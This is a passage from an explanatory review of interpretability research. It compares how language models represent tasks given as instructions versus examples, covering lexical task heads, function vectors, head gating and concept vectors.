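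Example-based prompts show that simple copying is an inadequate explanation. "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" contains neither "city" nor "capital", yet L16 H25 also gives "cities" for this prompt. A head that could only copy the name of a task would drop out of the example-based set, making the 73% overlap harder to reach. Copying does occur in example-based prompts, but it tends to pick up the wrong words. When the examples include "revoke: grant", L25 H14 decodes to "Rev", "rev" and "revoke".

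The clearest single case is L13 H22 on antonyms. This head ranks "opposite" and "reverse" highly, along with words for the same idea in other languages, after both the instruction "The antonym of push is" and the examples "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:". Neither prompt contains either word, so the head must be using something more abstract than the letters of the prompt.

Yang and colleagues expect the earlier stage, in which the model detects the task, to differ considerably between the two prompt styles, even though both lead to the common signal. The same head could receive "city" almost directly from an instruction, or the result of a comparison between London and Seoul from the examples. The processing that the two styles share would then begin partway through the model.

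### Could they be summarising the example answers?

Copying isn't the only way that a list of examples could produce "cities". *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that task vectors often decode to words from the set of possible answers, particularly in the older model GPT-J, and gives a simple explanation. Imagine that one half of each hidden state stores the input and the other half stores the output. In this simplified model, the task vector is a weighted sum of the examples, so its output half is

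*a*₁ × London + *a*₂ × Seoul + …

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are weights. Decoding reads the output half and finds a blend of the example answers. The vectors for London and Seoul presumably have "city" in common, and a blend could bring that out. "Cities" would then be a by-product of averaging some cities, and the model need not have represented the task at all.

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, report decodings that fit both views. They studied models that accept images as well as text, and decoded whole hidden states from a middle layer of one of them, Idefics2. These were the top five tokens after text examples, leaving out repeated spellings:

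| Task | Decoded words |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | headquarters, cities, city, cidade, centro |
| Country to currency | currency, dollar, dollars |
| Animal to Latin name | species, genus, habitat, mamm, american |
| Food to colour | yellow, pink, green, purple, orange |

The words for food colours are possible answers, as the blending explanation predicts. The row with "species" and "genus" is closer to a description of the task, because those words are not Latin names of animals.

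The blending account fits the evidence from individual heads less well. The antonym examples have the answers "wide", "confront" and "grant", and no obvious mixture of these gives "opposite", which describes the relation between each input and its answer. The account also doesn't easily explain why L16 H25 produces nearly the same words for instructions, which contain no example answers to blend. Blending remains plausible for tasks whose answers all belong to one category, such as cities, currencies or French words. Most of the 17 tasks are of this kind, so antonyms and the two sequence tasks are more informative than their number suggests.

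Luo and colleagues also compared instructions with examples by patching whole task vectors. They took a vector from text, inserted it while the model processed an image, and checked whether the model performed the task on the image with no other indication of what the task was. A vector from one instruction worked about as well as a vector from five examples. This result supports the idea of a common representation, and it comes from a different group using different models and a method that doesn't depend on lists of words.

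The two vectors were not identical, though, and their average performed 18% better than the five-example vector alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction supplies a general definition, less biased by the choice of examples, while the examples clarify the format of the answer.

### How lenient are the thresholds?

The threshold of one word in ten, on one prompt in ten, is low. For the synonym task, L6 H2 decodes to "é", "synonym", "kop", "atis" and "cep". It passes because of "synonym", although the rest of its output is unintelligible.

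A head whose ten top tokens were drawn at random could practically never pass on 10% of a large set of prompts. The longest lists have around 20 entries, and Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the probability of hitting a 22-entry list on any one prompt would be about 10 × 22 / 128,000, or 0.2%.

A more realistic worry is that some heads favour a few common words whatever the task. L31 H17 decodes to "wrong", "such", "that" and "same" after the antonym examples, and to "wrong", "same", "who" and "following" after the next-item examples. It passes on the next-item task because that task's list includes "following", though it probably isn't encoding anything about sequences. Heads like this would tend to pass under both prompting styles and so inflate the overlap.

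Yang and colleagues reran the selection on Llama-3.1-8B with different values of *n*, *k* and *p*. Requiring more matching words, or matches on more prompts, left fewer heads, and looking further down the ranking added some. The definition guarantees the direction of these changes, but the analysis shows how quickly the counts change. They reported the number of heads and not the overlap between styles, so the analysis can't establish whether the 73% figure depends on the thresholds.

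The measured overlap between prompt styles might depend on the threshold for counting a head as one that names the task. For example, a head that names the task on 90% of example-based prompts and 12% of instruction-based ones would count for both styles at a threshold of 10%, but only for example-based prompts at 20%. A stricter threshold could also increase the overlap by removing borderline heads that qualify under one style and just miss under the other. Plotting the overlap at several thresholds would show whether the choice of threshold affects the result.

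The patching results are some evidence that the heads didn't pass by accident, because heads that did would be unlikely to restore the task. But Yang and colleagues patched the heads as a group, so a few of them could account for the whole effect.

### Who chose the words?

The lists were a matter of judgement, and they differ in length and breadth. The English-to-French list has four entries, all spellings of "French" or "français". The list for producers has 22, including "institution" and "organisation", and the one for musical instruments includes "device". A head can qualify more easily when the list is longer or vaguer, so a task with more lexical task heads doesn't necessarily have a stronger representation.

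To check for bias, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta to write their own word lists. With the new lists, they found similar numbers of heads, and with the lists' words combined, they found heads in similar places in the model. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one group's odd choice of words. However, this check doesn't test the thresholds, and any sensible list for capitals will contain "city" whoever writes it.

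A better list also can't reveal a task that the model doesn't encode in words. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens appears to work, a feature may be represented differently in different layers, and the lens decodes every layer as though it were the last. A head in layer 13 could encode "find the opposite" in a form that later layers use but the lens decodes as nonsense. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such components, which could be one reason patching recovers so little on some tasks.

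### Before and after instruction tuning

Most of these results come from models that had extra training to follow instructions, so that training might have created the common heads. Yang and colleagues compared three such models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with their base versions, which had not had this training. The base models also had lexical task heads, though fewer for most tasks. These were largely the same heads as in the tuned versions, and patching them had comparable effects.

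It seems that predicting ordinary text is enough for a model to develop heads that name tasks, and that later training adds to them. Luo and colleagues found that task vectors also stayed similar when developers trained a language model further to handle images. They gave two models the same text examples before and after this training and compared the task vectors using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.95 for one model and 0.89 for the other, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs.

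The comparison of base and tuned models covers the number, location and effect of the heads. Yang and colleagues present results on the overlap between instructions and examples for six models, all instruction-tuned. Base models may have the same heads but use them less consistently when the task comes as an instruction, since they have had less training in following instructions.

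## Weak or competing task signals as the cause of wrong answers

If instructions and examples activate mostly the same lexical task heads, something else must explain why one prompt succeeds and another fails. Yang and colleagues point to the strength of the task signal. When it is weak, the model may answer with whatever it most readily associates with the subject.

One of their examples is the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. Dodge made the car. A model may be able to retrieve this fact and still answer with the name of the film.

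### From the task to the answer

In Yang and colleagues' account, lexical task heads first signal the task, and retrieval heads then supply the answer. Earlier research on factual recall found that retrieval heads extract many things connected with a subject, such as "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos" for Japan, so they need some guidance. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the task signal acts as a filter, so that "Tokyo" ranks highest when the task is to name a capital.

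Some invented scores show why the strength of the signal would matter. Suppose that, without any task signal, the film's title scores 6 and "Dodge" scores 4. A weak signal for "company" might add 1 point to "Dodge", leaving it below the title at 5. A signal that added 3 points would raise it to 7, above the title. If the program always takes the top-scoring token, a gradual increase in the signal can abruptly switch the answer from wrong to right.

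Some lexical task heads come too late to guide retrieval heads, because a head can influence only the layers after it. For example, L31 H7 decodes to "French" in the translation task, but it is in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so no retrieval heads come after it. It may still affect the answer by directly raising the scores of French words.

### Signal strength in successful and failed prompts

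Yang and colleagues first compared prompts that the model answered correctly with prompts that it got wrong. The correct prompts activated more of the shared heads. The heads' outputs were also larger on average, as measured by the L2 norm, which is the length of a vector:

‖*v*‖ = √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² + … + *v*ₙ²)

The vector (3, 4) has a norm of 5, and (6, 8) has a norm of 10, so doubling every number in a head's output doubles its norm.

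A norm measures the size of an output but not its content, so a large output from L16 H25 could mean "companies" or "countries". Counting active heads is a useful complement because a head counts as active only if its output decodes to a word for the right task.

There are reasons to be careful with this comparison. If Yang and colleagues reused some of the correct prompts they had used to select the shared heads, heads that barely passed the threshold by luck would tend to look less active in the failed prompts. A model may also have seen little about an obscure product, which could both weaken the task signal and make the producer harder to retrieve. Comparing two wordings of a question about the same product would separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject. The detailed results also claim the difference only for "some" correct prompts.

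### More examples as more evidence

Example-based prompts usually work better with more examples, and Yang and colleagues think lexical task heads could be part of the reason. As they added examples, more of these heads became active and their outputs grew. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy correlated positively with the heads' activity.

The strength of this result depends on how tasks are counted, which Yang and colleagues describe in two ways. In one place, they count 14 of 17 tasks as having a positive correlation between accuracy and either the number of heads or the size of their outputs. About 13 would by chance (17 × 0.75) if the two correlations were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative. Elsewhere, they give the same total for output size alone, which is much stronger evidence because chance would give only 8 or 9. But each data point in these correlations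 is for a different number of examples, so anything else that grows with the number of examples, such as how reliably the model follows the answer format, would also correlate with accuracy.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of why more examples help. They treat the model as weighing two possibilities, that a concept applies or that it doesn't, and each example as a piece of evidence. Their formula for the log-odds is

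log-odds = *b* + *γN*^(1 − *α*) + *am*

Here *N* is the number of examples, *b* is the model's initial leaning, *γ* is the weight of the evidence, and *α* controls how quickly further examples lose influence. The last term represents steering, in which researchers add a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards the concept; *m* is the strength of the push, and *a* is the effect per unit of strength. The probability that the model acts on the concept is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

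Suppose that *b* = −4, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, so that the log-odds without steering are √*N* − 4:

| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering (*am* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 73% | 88% |
| 64 | 98% | 99% |

The probability rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Steering shifts the whole curve, so the model reaches 50% after 9 examples instead of 16. In general, the crossover comes at

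*N*\* = (−(*am* + *b*)/*γ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a statement is something the model would say. The examples gave the answers of a persona the model would normally avoid, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The researchers used up to 128 examples and varied the strength of the steering. At steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

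Yang and colleagues suggest that lexical task heads might carry out this accumulation of evidence. Scaling up the heads' outputs would then resemble steering, because it strengthens the signal without adding examples. If they are right, the signal from the heads should grow roughly in proportion to *N*^(1 − *α*), with each new example adding less than the last. Yang and colleagues report that the heads' activity rises but don't fit a curve to it, and the two groups studied different tasks, so the link remains tentative.

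The formula also has no term for wording, so it gives the same prediction for two prompts with nine examples each, even if one works and the other fails. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to the model's average behaviour and considered only concepts with two possible values. A clearer instruction might raise *b*, and better-chosen examples might raise *γ*, but the formula can't explain prompt sensitivity until someone measures those effects.

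*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) complicates the idea that the task signal builds up steadily through the prompt. It found that task representations that transfer to other prompts become active only at certain tokens, although researchers can reliably decode which task it is throughout the context. A model can therefore encode a task at one position without yet having a signal there that makes it perform the task. Yang and colleagues at least measured the heads at the last token, where the model needs an active signal to produce its answer.

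### Repairing failed prompts

A weak signal might accompany failure without causing it, so Yang and colleagues also intervened on the model. They averaged the heads' outputs on prompts the model had answered correctly, scaled these averages, and patched them into prompts it had got wrong. Accuracy started at zero because they used only failed prompts, but as they increased the scaling factor, the model began to answer some of them correctly.

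Yang and colleagues plot the share of prompts repaired in each task, but they give no numbers in the text and write only that the method fixes "a portion" of them. The recovery of 10% to 90% was for bare prompts, so it isn't an estimate of this share. A successful repair also may not show what originally caused the failure.

In some tasks, the patch could contain the answer. The musicians in the instrument task play the guitar, piano, violin or trumpet. If many of the correct prompts are about guitarists, averaging the heads' outputs won't remove "guitar". A head can carry the answer along with the task. For a question about the guitarist Tom Fletcher, L21 H14 decodes to both "guitar" and "instrument". Patching such a head could repair failed prompts about other guitarists without making the model retrieve anything. This problem is much smaller for capitals, because nearly every country has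 a different one.

The fourth analysis uses the same intervention to test the link between the two stages. As the signal from the lexical task heads grew, more retrieval heads decoded to the correct answer, and each added more to that answer's score. In the capitals task, the patch carries very little of any one answer, so the retrieval heads are most likely responding to the task signal.

This is good evidence that the first stage influences the second, but weaker evidence that the first stage works as a filter. A filter should raise "Tokyo" and either lower "kimonos" or leave it unchanged, whereas a signal that only made the retrieval heads more active would raise both. The reported measurements cover only the correct answer, so they can't distinguish the two.

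### Examples that suggest another task

A model can also fail because the prompt activates the wrong task. Yang and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its producer and its country, so that example fits either task. The model answered "America", which is a country and not a producer.

This answer is wrong. Apple is not a country, so only "name the producer" fits both examples. A person reading both examples could rule out the other task, but the second example still seems to have pulled the model towards it.

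To test this, Yang and colleagues put the misleading pair in a set of prompts that asked about various products. The control prompts asked about the same products with the same number of examples, but used clear pairs such as "Gmail: Google". With the misleading pair, fewer heads encoded the producer task, and those that did had weaker outputs. The heads for naming a country were more active than in the control prompts.

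A head such as L16 H25 can serve both tasks, so some of the competition may happen within single heads, with the output moving from "companies" towards "countries". Measuring how far each head's output points in either direction would show this more clearly than measuring the output's size.

There is independent evidence that models can keep several tasks active at once. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models prompts that mixed examples of three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each in random order. In one set, some examples paired a country with its capital, others with its continent, and others with its own name in capital letters. The models gave substantial probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks in every set. Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition and describe it with an approximate formula:

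P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum is over all the tasks the prompt might call for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for the Bluesmobile the model gives the producer task a weight of 0.6 and the country task 0.4. The producer is hard to recall, so "Dodge" has a probability of only 0.5 within the producer task, while "America" has 0.9 within the country task. "Dodge" then gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and "America" gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the model gives the wrong answer even though the right task has more weight. If a clearer prompt raised the weight of the producer task to 0.7, "Dodge" would be more likely, at 0.35 to 0.27.

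Xiong and colleagues also found that when they mixed examples of two tasks, the model's task vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks. When they patched a blend of those two vectors into Llama-3 8B, the model assigned probability to both answers, but it assigned more to irrelevant outputs than it did with mixed examples. The blend therefore only partly explains how the model responds to mixed examples.

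The mixture rarely shows in the finished reply. After producing its first token, the model tends to continue with a single task. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse. A user who sees "America" can't tell whether "Dodge" was almost as likely or very unlikely.

### When the wrong answer fits the examples

Yang and colleagues repeated the ambiguity test with lists of numbers. The model had to work out from two examples that it should select the even number:

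| Prompt | First example | Second example | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | [2, 5] → 2 | [3, 4] → 4 | Choose the even number |
| Ambiguous | [2, 5] → 2 | [4, 3] → 4 | Choose the even number, or choose the first number |

Accuracy was 94% with the clear examples and 0% with the ambiguous ones. The lists in the final question were the same in both conditions.

The paper's sample prompt for the ambiguous condition ends with [6, 1], for which both rules give 6. A model that followed either rule would get this right, so an accuracy of 0% must come from lists such as [1, 6], where the even number is second. The model presumably chose the first number almost every time.

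This is hard to call an error, because both rules explain the examples perfectly and "choose the first number" is arguably simpler. The 0% shows which rule the model follows when the examples fit both. By Romanou and colleagues' test, changing from clear to ambiguous examples does not preserve meaning, because it removes the information needed to identify the intended rule. The result is evidence about how models resolve ambiguity, not about their sensitivity to equivalent prompts. The missile prompt is closer to the everyday problem, since its examples do determine the task.

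Experiments by Xiong and colleagues suggest that such preferences are common. Their models often favoured one task, although every task had 20 examples. In a prompt that mixed sums written in digits and in three languages, Llama-3 70B gave one form of the answer a probability of 52% and the other three 11% to 22% each. In the ambiguous lists, the even number may likewise have kept a fair amount of probability even though accuracy was zero.

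The internal results for the number lists agree with those for products. The ambiguous examples weakened the signal for the even rule and activated heads for the first-number rule. The first-number heads decode to "first", "starting" and "beginning", which clearly match their rule. The words for the even-rule heads include "pair", "two" and "duo", which describe a list of two numbers at least as well as they describe evenness, so some of these heads may encode the format of the input instead of the rule.

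### Removing what the task doesn't need

In *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from a similar idea, that possible answers compete. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model may answer "President" when the intended task was to give the person's gender. They argue that the hidden state for a prompt without examples contains information for many possible tasks, and that examples help by removing information the intended task doesn't need.

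To test the first part of this, they inserted a filter that compressed the hidden state into a few dimensions and then expanded it. They trained the filter on correct answers and left the rest of the model unchanged. Filters that kept only 0.7% of the dimensions raised accuracy on bare prompts from near zero to a high level. The filter also learned which words to use for the answers, such as "positive" and "negative", so the improvement didn't come only from removing dimensions.

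They then looked for attention heads that do the same job when a prompt contains examples. They switched off heads one at a time, measured how much of the remaining information was relevant to the task, and labelled those that contributed most as denoising heads. The clearest evidence comes from prompts in which none of the eight examples has the correct label, so the model can't copy the answer. These are the average accuracies on six classification datasets:

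| Model | All heads working | Denoising heads off | Same number of random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3-8B | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 23.5% | 11.6% | 26.8% |

Switching off the denoising heads reduced accuracy proportionally less when the correct label appeared among the examples. In that case, Llama 3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%.

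These results support the idea that a bare prompt leaves several tasks possible and that examples narrow them down. They fit less well with the claim that instructions and examples produce a shared signal. When Cho and colleagues replaced the examples with an instruction, accuracy improved but their measures of information removal barely changed from those for a bare prompt, so instructions must help in some other way. The two findings are compatible if the removal is an extra step that examples trigger alongside the lexical task heads, but neither group has tested this.

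The filter also failed on countries and capitals, where no version beat the bare prompt. Cho and colleagues explain that each country has its own capital, so the model can't discard information about the country without losing the answer. The filter did help link people with their professions, because many people share a profession. Many products also share a producer, so removing information might help a model name Dodge as the producer of the Bluesmobile.

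## The view that different prompts use different mechanisms

The 73% overlap that Yang and colleagues found applies only to heads that name the task. When researchers instead rank heads by how much they raise the probability of the right answer, instructions and examples share only a few top heads. Researchers have also disabled one prompting style while leaving the other largely working. The heads that represent a concept most consistently across formats also seem to do little to produce answers. These findings are the strongest argument against a single task representation.

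### From task vectors to function vectors

Most of this evidence builds on methods from 2023. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson took task vectors from a middle layer, at the last arrow of prompts such as "Apple → Red; Lime → Green; Plum →". They then inserted the vector at the arrow in a prompt without examples, such as "Corn →". The vector came from a prompt about plums, so it held no information about corn. With the vector inserted, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had when the prompt included examples, across 18 tasks. Without examples or a vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

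The inserted vector could override the examples in a prompt. When the examples called for the last item in a list but the vector came from the task of choosing the first, the model chose the first item 78% of the time. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes a less abstract interpretation: the vector acts like a single representative example. If that is right, there is little reason to expect an instruction to produce the same vector.

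Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the signal to particular attention heads. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on example-based prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last position. Write the average for head *h* on task *t* as *ā*(*h*, *t*).
2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt so that they no longer match the inputs, as in "England: Seoul; Korea: London; Japan:".
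3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the output of one head with its average. The gain in the probability of the right answer is the head's causal indirect effect: CIE(*h*) = P(answer | shuffled prompt, *h* set to *ā*(*h*, *t*)) − P(answer | shuffled prompt).
4. Average this effect over many prompts and tasks, and select the set *A* of heads with the highest scores.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads. The sum, *v*ₜ = Σ *ā*(*h*, *t*) over all *h* in *A*, is the function vector for task *t*.

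If replacing one head's output raises the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.10 to 0.14, that head's effect on the prompt is 0.04. The ranking combines effects from all tasks, so the vectors for antonyms and capitals come from the same heads and differ only in what those heads output.

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the hidden state at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. These are average accuracies on six tasks:

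| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (10 heads) | Shuffled examples | 39% | 91% |
| GPT-J (10 heads) | No examples | 6% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B (100 heads) | Shuffled examples | 52% | 97% |
| Llama 2 70B (100 heads) | No examples | 8% | 84% |

The test included only inputs that the model answered correctly when given ten intact examples, so the percentages are shares of those inputs.

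Function vectors also worked in prompts that looked very different from the ones they came from. In 20 other layouts without examples, they raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6% to 40%. In the prompt 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of *x*, the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the right antonym from 1.5% to 55%. These results are the best evidence that function vectors represent the task rather than the prompt. But all the vectors came from prompts with examples, so the experiments couldn't show whether an instruction produces the same vector.

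### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues made that comparison in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they needed another way to make a prompt uninformative. They used three, all matched approximately to the real instruction in length and in how probable the model found the text. For the instruction "Create an opposing term", the replacements included:

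| Kind of replacement | Example |
|---|---|
| Tokens sampled from the model | "Success bearings line example" |
| Text from Wikipedia | "The adult cattle egret" |
| An instruction for another task | "Provide the plural version" |

Davidson and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, write short and long instructions for each of 50 datasets, and kept the five that worked best for each model and dataset. They then patched the heads' average outputs into the uninformative prompts, ranked the heads and built vectors from the top 20.

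The instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare prompts from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instructions themselves worked much better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 85% with the five best instructions and 8% with none. Still, a few attention heads carried enough of the instruction for the model to perform many of the tasks.

The top 20 heads for instructions were mostly different from the top 20 for examples:

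| Models | Heads in the model | Shared by both top-20 lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base and instruction-tuned | 672 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 1,024 | 4 | 0.4 |

The last column shows the overlap expected between two random lists of 20. The real lists overlap about ten times as much, so the result doesn't support two wholly separate mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues describe the mechanisms as different but partly overlapping. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, and their outputs for the two styles were more similar in later layers.

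A cut-off at 20 may also exaggerate the difference. A few heads have large effects when the prompt contains examples, but the effect of an instruction is spread more evenly across heads. In the four Llama models above, the top 20 example heads had average effects 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of the top 20 instruction heads. When many heads have similar scores, small differences determine which ones are in the top 20. Davidson and colleagues found that the lists changed little with the length of the instructions or the kind of uninformative text, which is evidence against pure noise. However, they ran each experiment with only one random seed.

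A more serious problem is that the two rankings used prompts damaged in different ways. Shuffled examples still show that the answer should be a capital city and lack only the link between each country and its capital, while "The adult cattle egret" gives no information about the task. A head that only signals "name a city" could therefore score well in the instruction test and poorly in the example test, even if both kinds of prompt activate it equally. Patching averages from both styles into the same damaged prompts would remove this difference.

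The choice of ranking method also affects which heads are identified. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task departs from their expected output on ordinary text. In one comparison, this method and causal ranking agreed on only 2 of 10 heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that function vectors did not work on bare prompts in Gemma 3 models, though they did in Qwen3. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

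### What each set of heads contributes

If the two styles used the same mechanism, their sets of heads should be interchangeable. Davidson and colleagues tested this by building mixed vectors, which take the heads from one style and the average outputs from the other. All the mixed vectors performed worse than the ordinary ones. Accuracy usually fell less when they combined instruction heads with outputs from examples than when they combined example heads with outputs from instructions. They concluded that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main example heads are less useful for instructions.

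They also measured how much each set of heads raised the probability of the right answer under each prompting style. The average effects per head for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points, were:

| Heads | Effect with examples | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Top 20 for instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Davidson and colleagues find the instruction heads more useful outside their own setting, because they have an effect of 0.37 with examples, while the example heads have an effect of 0.19 with instructions. But examples produce larger effects to begin with. As a share of the effect of the best heads for each style, the instruction heads reach 25% with examples (0.37 / 1.47), and the example heads reach 28% with instructions (0.19 / 0.67). The example heads have a larger lead on this relative measure in the other three Llama models, with 50%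 to 21% in the base Llama-3.2-3B.

Davidson and colleagues argue that the asymmetry isn't just a matter of scale, because the median head has a larger effect with instructions. But the median head has almost no effect with either prompt style, so it is a poor guide to the top 20 heads. The accuracy results are also weak evidence, because the better mixed vector contains outputs from examples, which may be the stronger signal whichever heads carry it. The results show that each set of heads works best for its own prompt style, but they don't establish which style is more basic.

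Training gives some independent evidence on that point. Function vectors from examples worked in every version of OLMo-2 released from different stages of training. Vectors from instructions worked less well in the base model, improved after fine-tuning on example responses, and improved again after training on people's preferences between responses. Davidson and colleagues also added instruction vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models. In three base models, this raised accuracy substantially, almost to the level of the tuned models. It seems the later layers of these base models could already use the signal, but the earlier layers were worse at producing it from an instruction.

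### Adding the two vectors together

Two vectors that carry different information should work better together than alone. Davidson and colleagues added both to the hidden state after the same layer, and in three of their four main models, accuracy was higher than with either vector alone. The exception was the base Llama-3.1-8B, for which that layer was a poor choice.

This result is ambiguous because adding both the instruction vector and the example vector makes the intervention stronger, which would happen even if the two were identical. Davidson and colleagues therefore added the same vector twice as a control, and in several cases this worked about as well as adding both, or better. Doubling was less effective when they chose the best layer for each model, and when they tested a vector in the kind of prompt it hadn't come from. Some of the benefit probably comes from complementary information,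 but they did not separate this from the effect of strength. The control's result also fits Yang and colleagues' finding that strengthening a task signal can repair a failed prompt.

### Disabling one style

A more direct test is to break one prompting style and see whether the other survives. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, gave every head in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. Zero switches the head off and 1 leaves it alone. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the gates, to minimise

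loss = *L*(style to keep) − *L*(style to disable)

where *L* is the negative log-probability of the correct answers. The loss falls when correct answers become more probable under one style and less probable under the other.

They trained the gates on five of Todd and colleagues' tasks and tested them on the sixth. When the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy was:

| Gates | With examples | With an instruction |
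|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Trained to disable instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Trained to disable examples | 0% | 21% |

The gates had never been trained on plurals, so they must have affected something several tasks have in common. The separation was cleaner for some tasks than for others. Instructions still worked well on three of the six tasks (capitals, French translation and the past tense) with examples disabled, and examples still worked well on four with instructions disabled. Nam and colleagues infer that the two mechanisms are separable but may share heads on some tasks.

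This is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than two lists with few heads in common, but it doesn't show where the mechanisms separate. If the two styles reach a common signal by different routes, as Yang and colleagues expect, closing the gates on one route would disable that style and spare the other, which is what Nam and colleagues found. The training also rewards any way of making the unwanted answers improbable, which could include disrupting how the model handles long lists of questions and answers without affecting how it works out the task. And the instruction prompts included one example, so they didn't test instructions alone.

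Other experiments by Nam and colleagues give reason to doubt that any one list of heads is the mechanism for a task. The researchers trained gates ten times on each of three datasets, which covered grammar, common-sense questions and mathematics. Across all tasks combined, 84% of heads helped or hindered the model in at least one run. On grammar, fewer than 2% helped in every run. The models seem to contain several combinations of heads that are each enough for the same task, so two different combinations needn't correspond to two kinds of prompt.

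### Concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether function vectors stay the same when only the format of the examples changes. They used seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and causes and effects, and presented each in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 prompts for each of four models from the Llama and Qwen families.

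For every attention head, they measured whether its output depended on the relation or on the format. Their method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. It compares the head's outputs for every pair of prompts using cosine similarity. A second table contains a 1 for each pair with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two tables, so it is high when prompts with the same relation tend to produce similar outputs. Here are two invented heads:

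| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended and antonym, multiple-choice | Yes (1) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Antonym, open-ended and plural, open-ended | No (0) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym, multiple-choice and plural, multiple-choice | No (0) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym, open-ended and plural, multiple-choice | No (0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An attention head scores higher if it tracks the relation than if it tracks the format. Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and call the result a concept vector.

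Function vectors behaved more like head B. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors from prompts of the same type had an average similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. For a single relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts had a similarity close to zero. The function vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer multiple-choice prompts with the chosen word instead of its letter, so the difference wasn't just due to the letter answers. Concept vectors also retained some trace of the format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within each type of prompt.

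The two methods also selected different heads. In all four models, the top five heads for causal effect and the top five for tracking the relation had none in common. The wider groups are related, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two top-20 lists shared only 1 head, but the two top-100 lists shared 28, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two translations from English into French. For the input "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each format. The largest changes in probability, in percentage points, were:

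| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for sweet, and the bracket comes from how the multiple-choice prompts mark their answers. The function vectors carried over the language or layout of their source as well as the relation. In a variant with Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English examples pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms, so the information they carry isn't specific to English.

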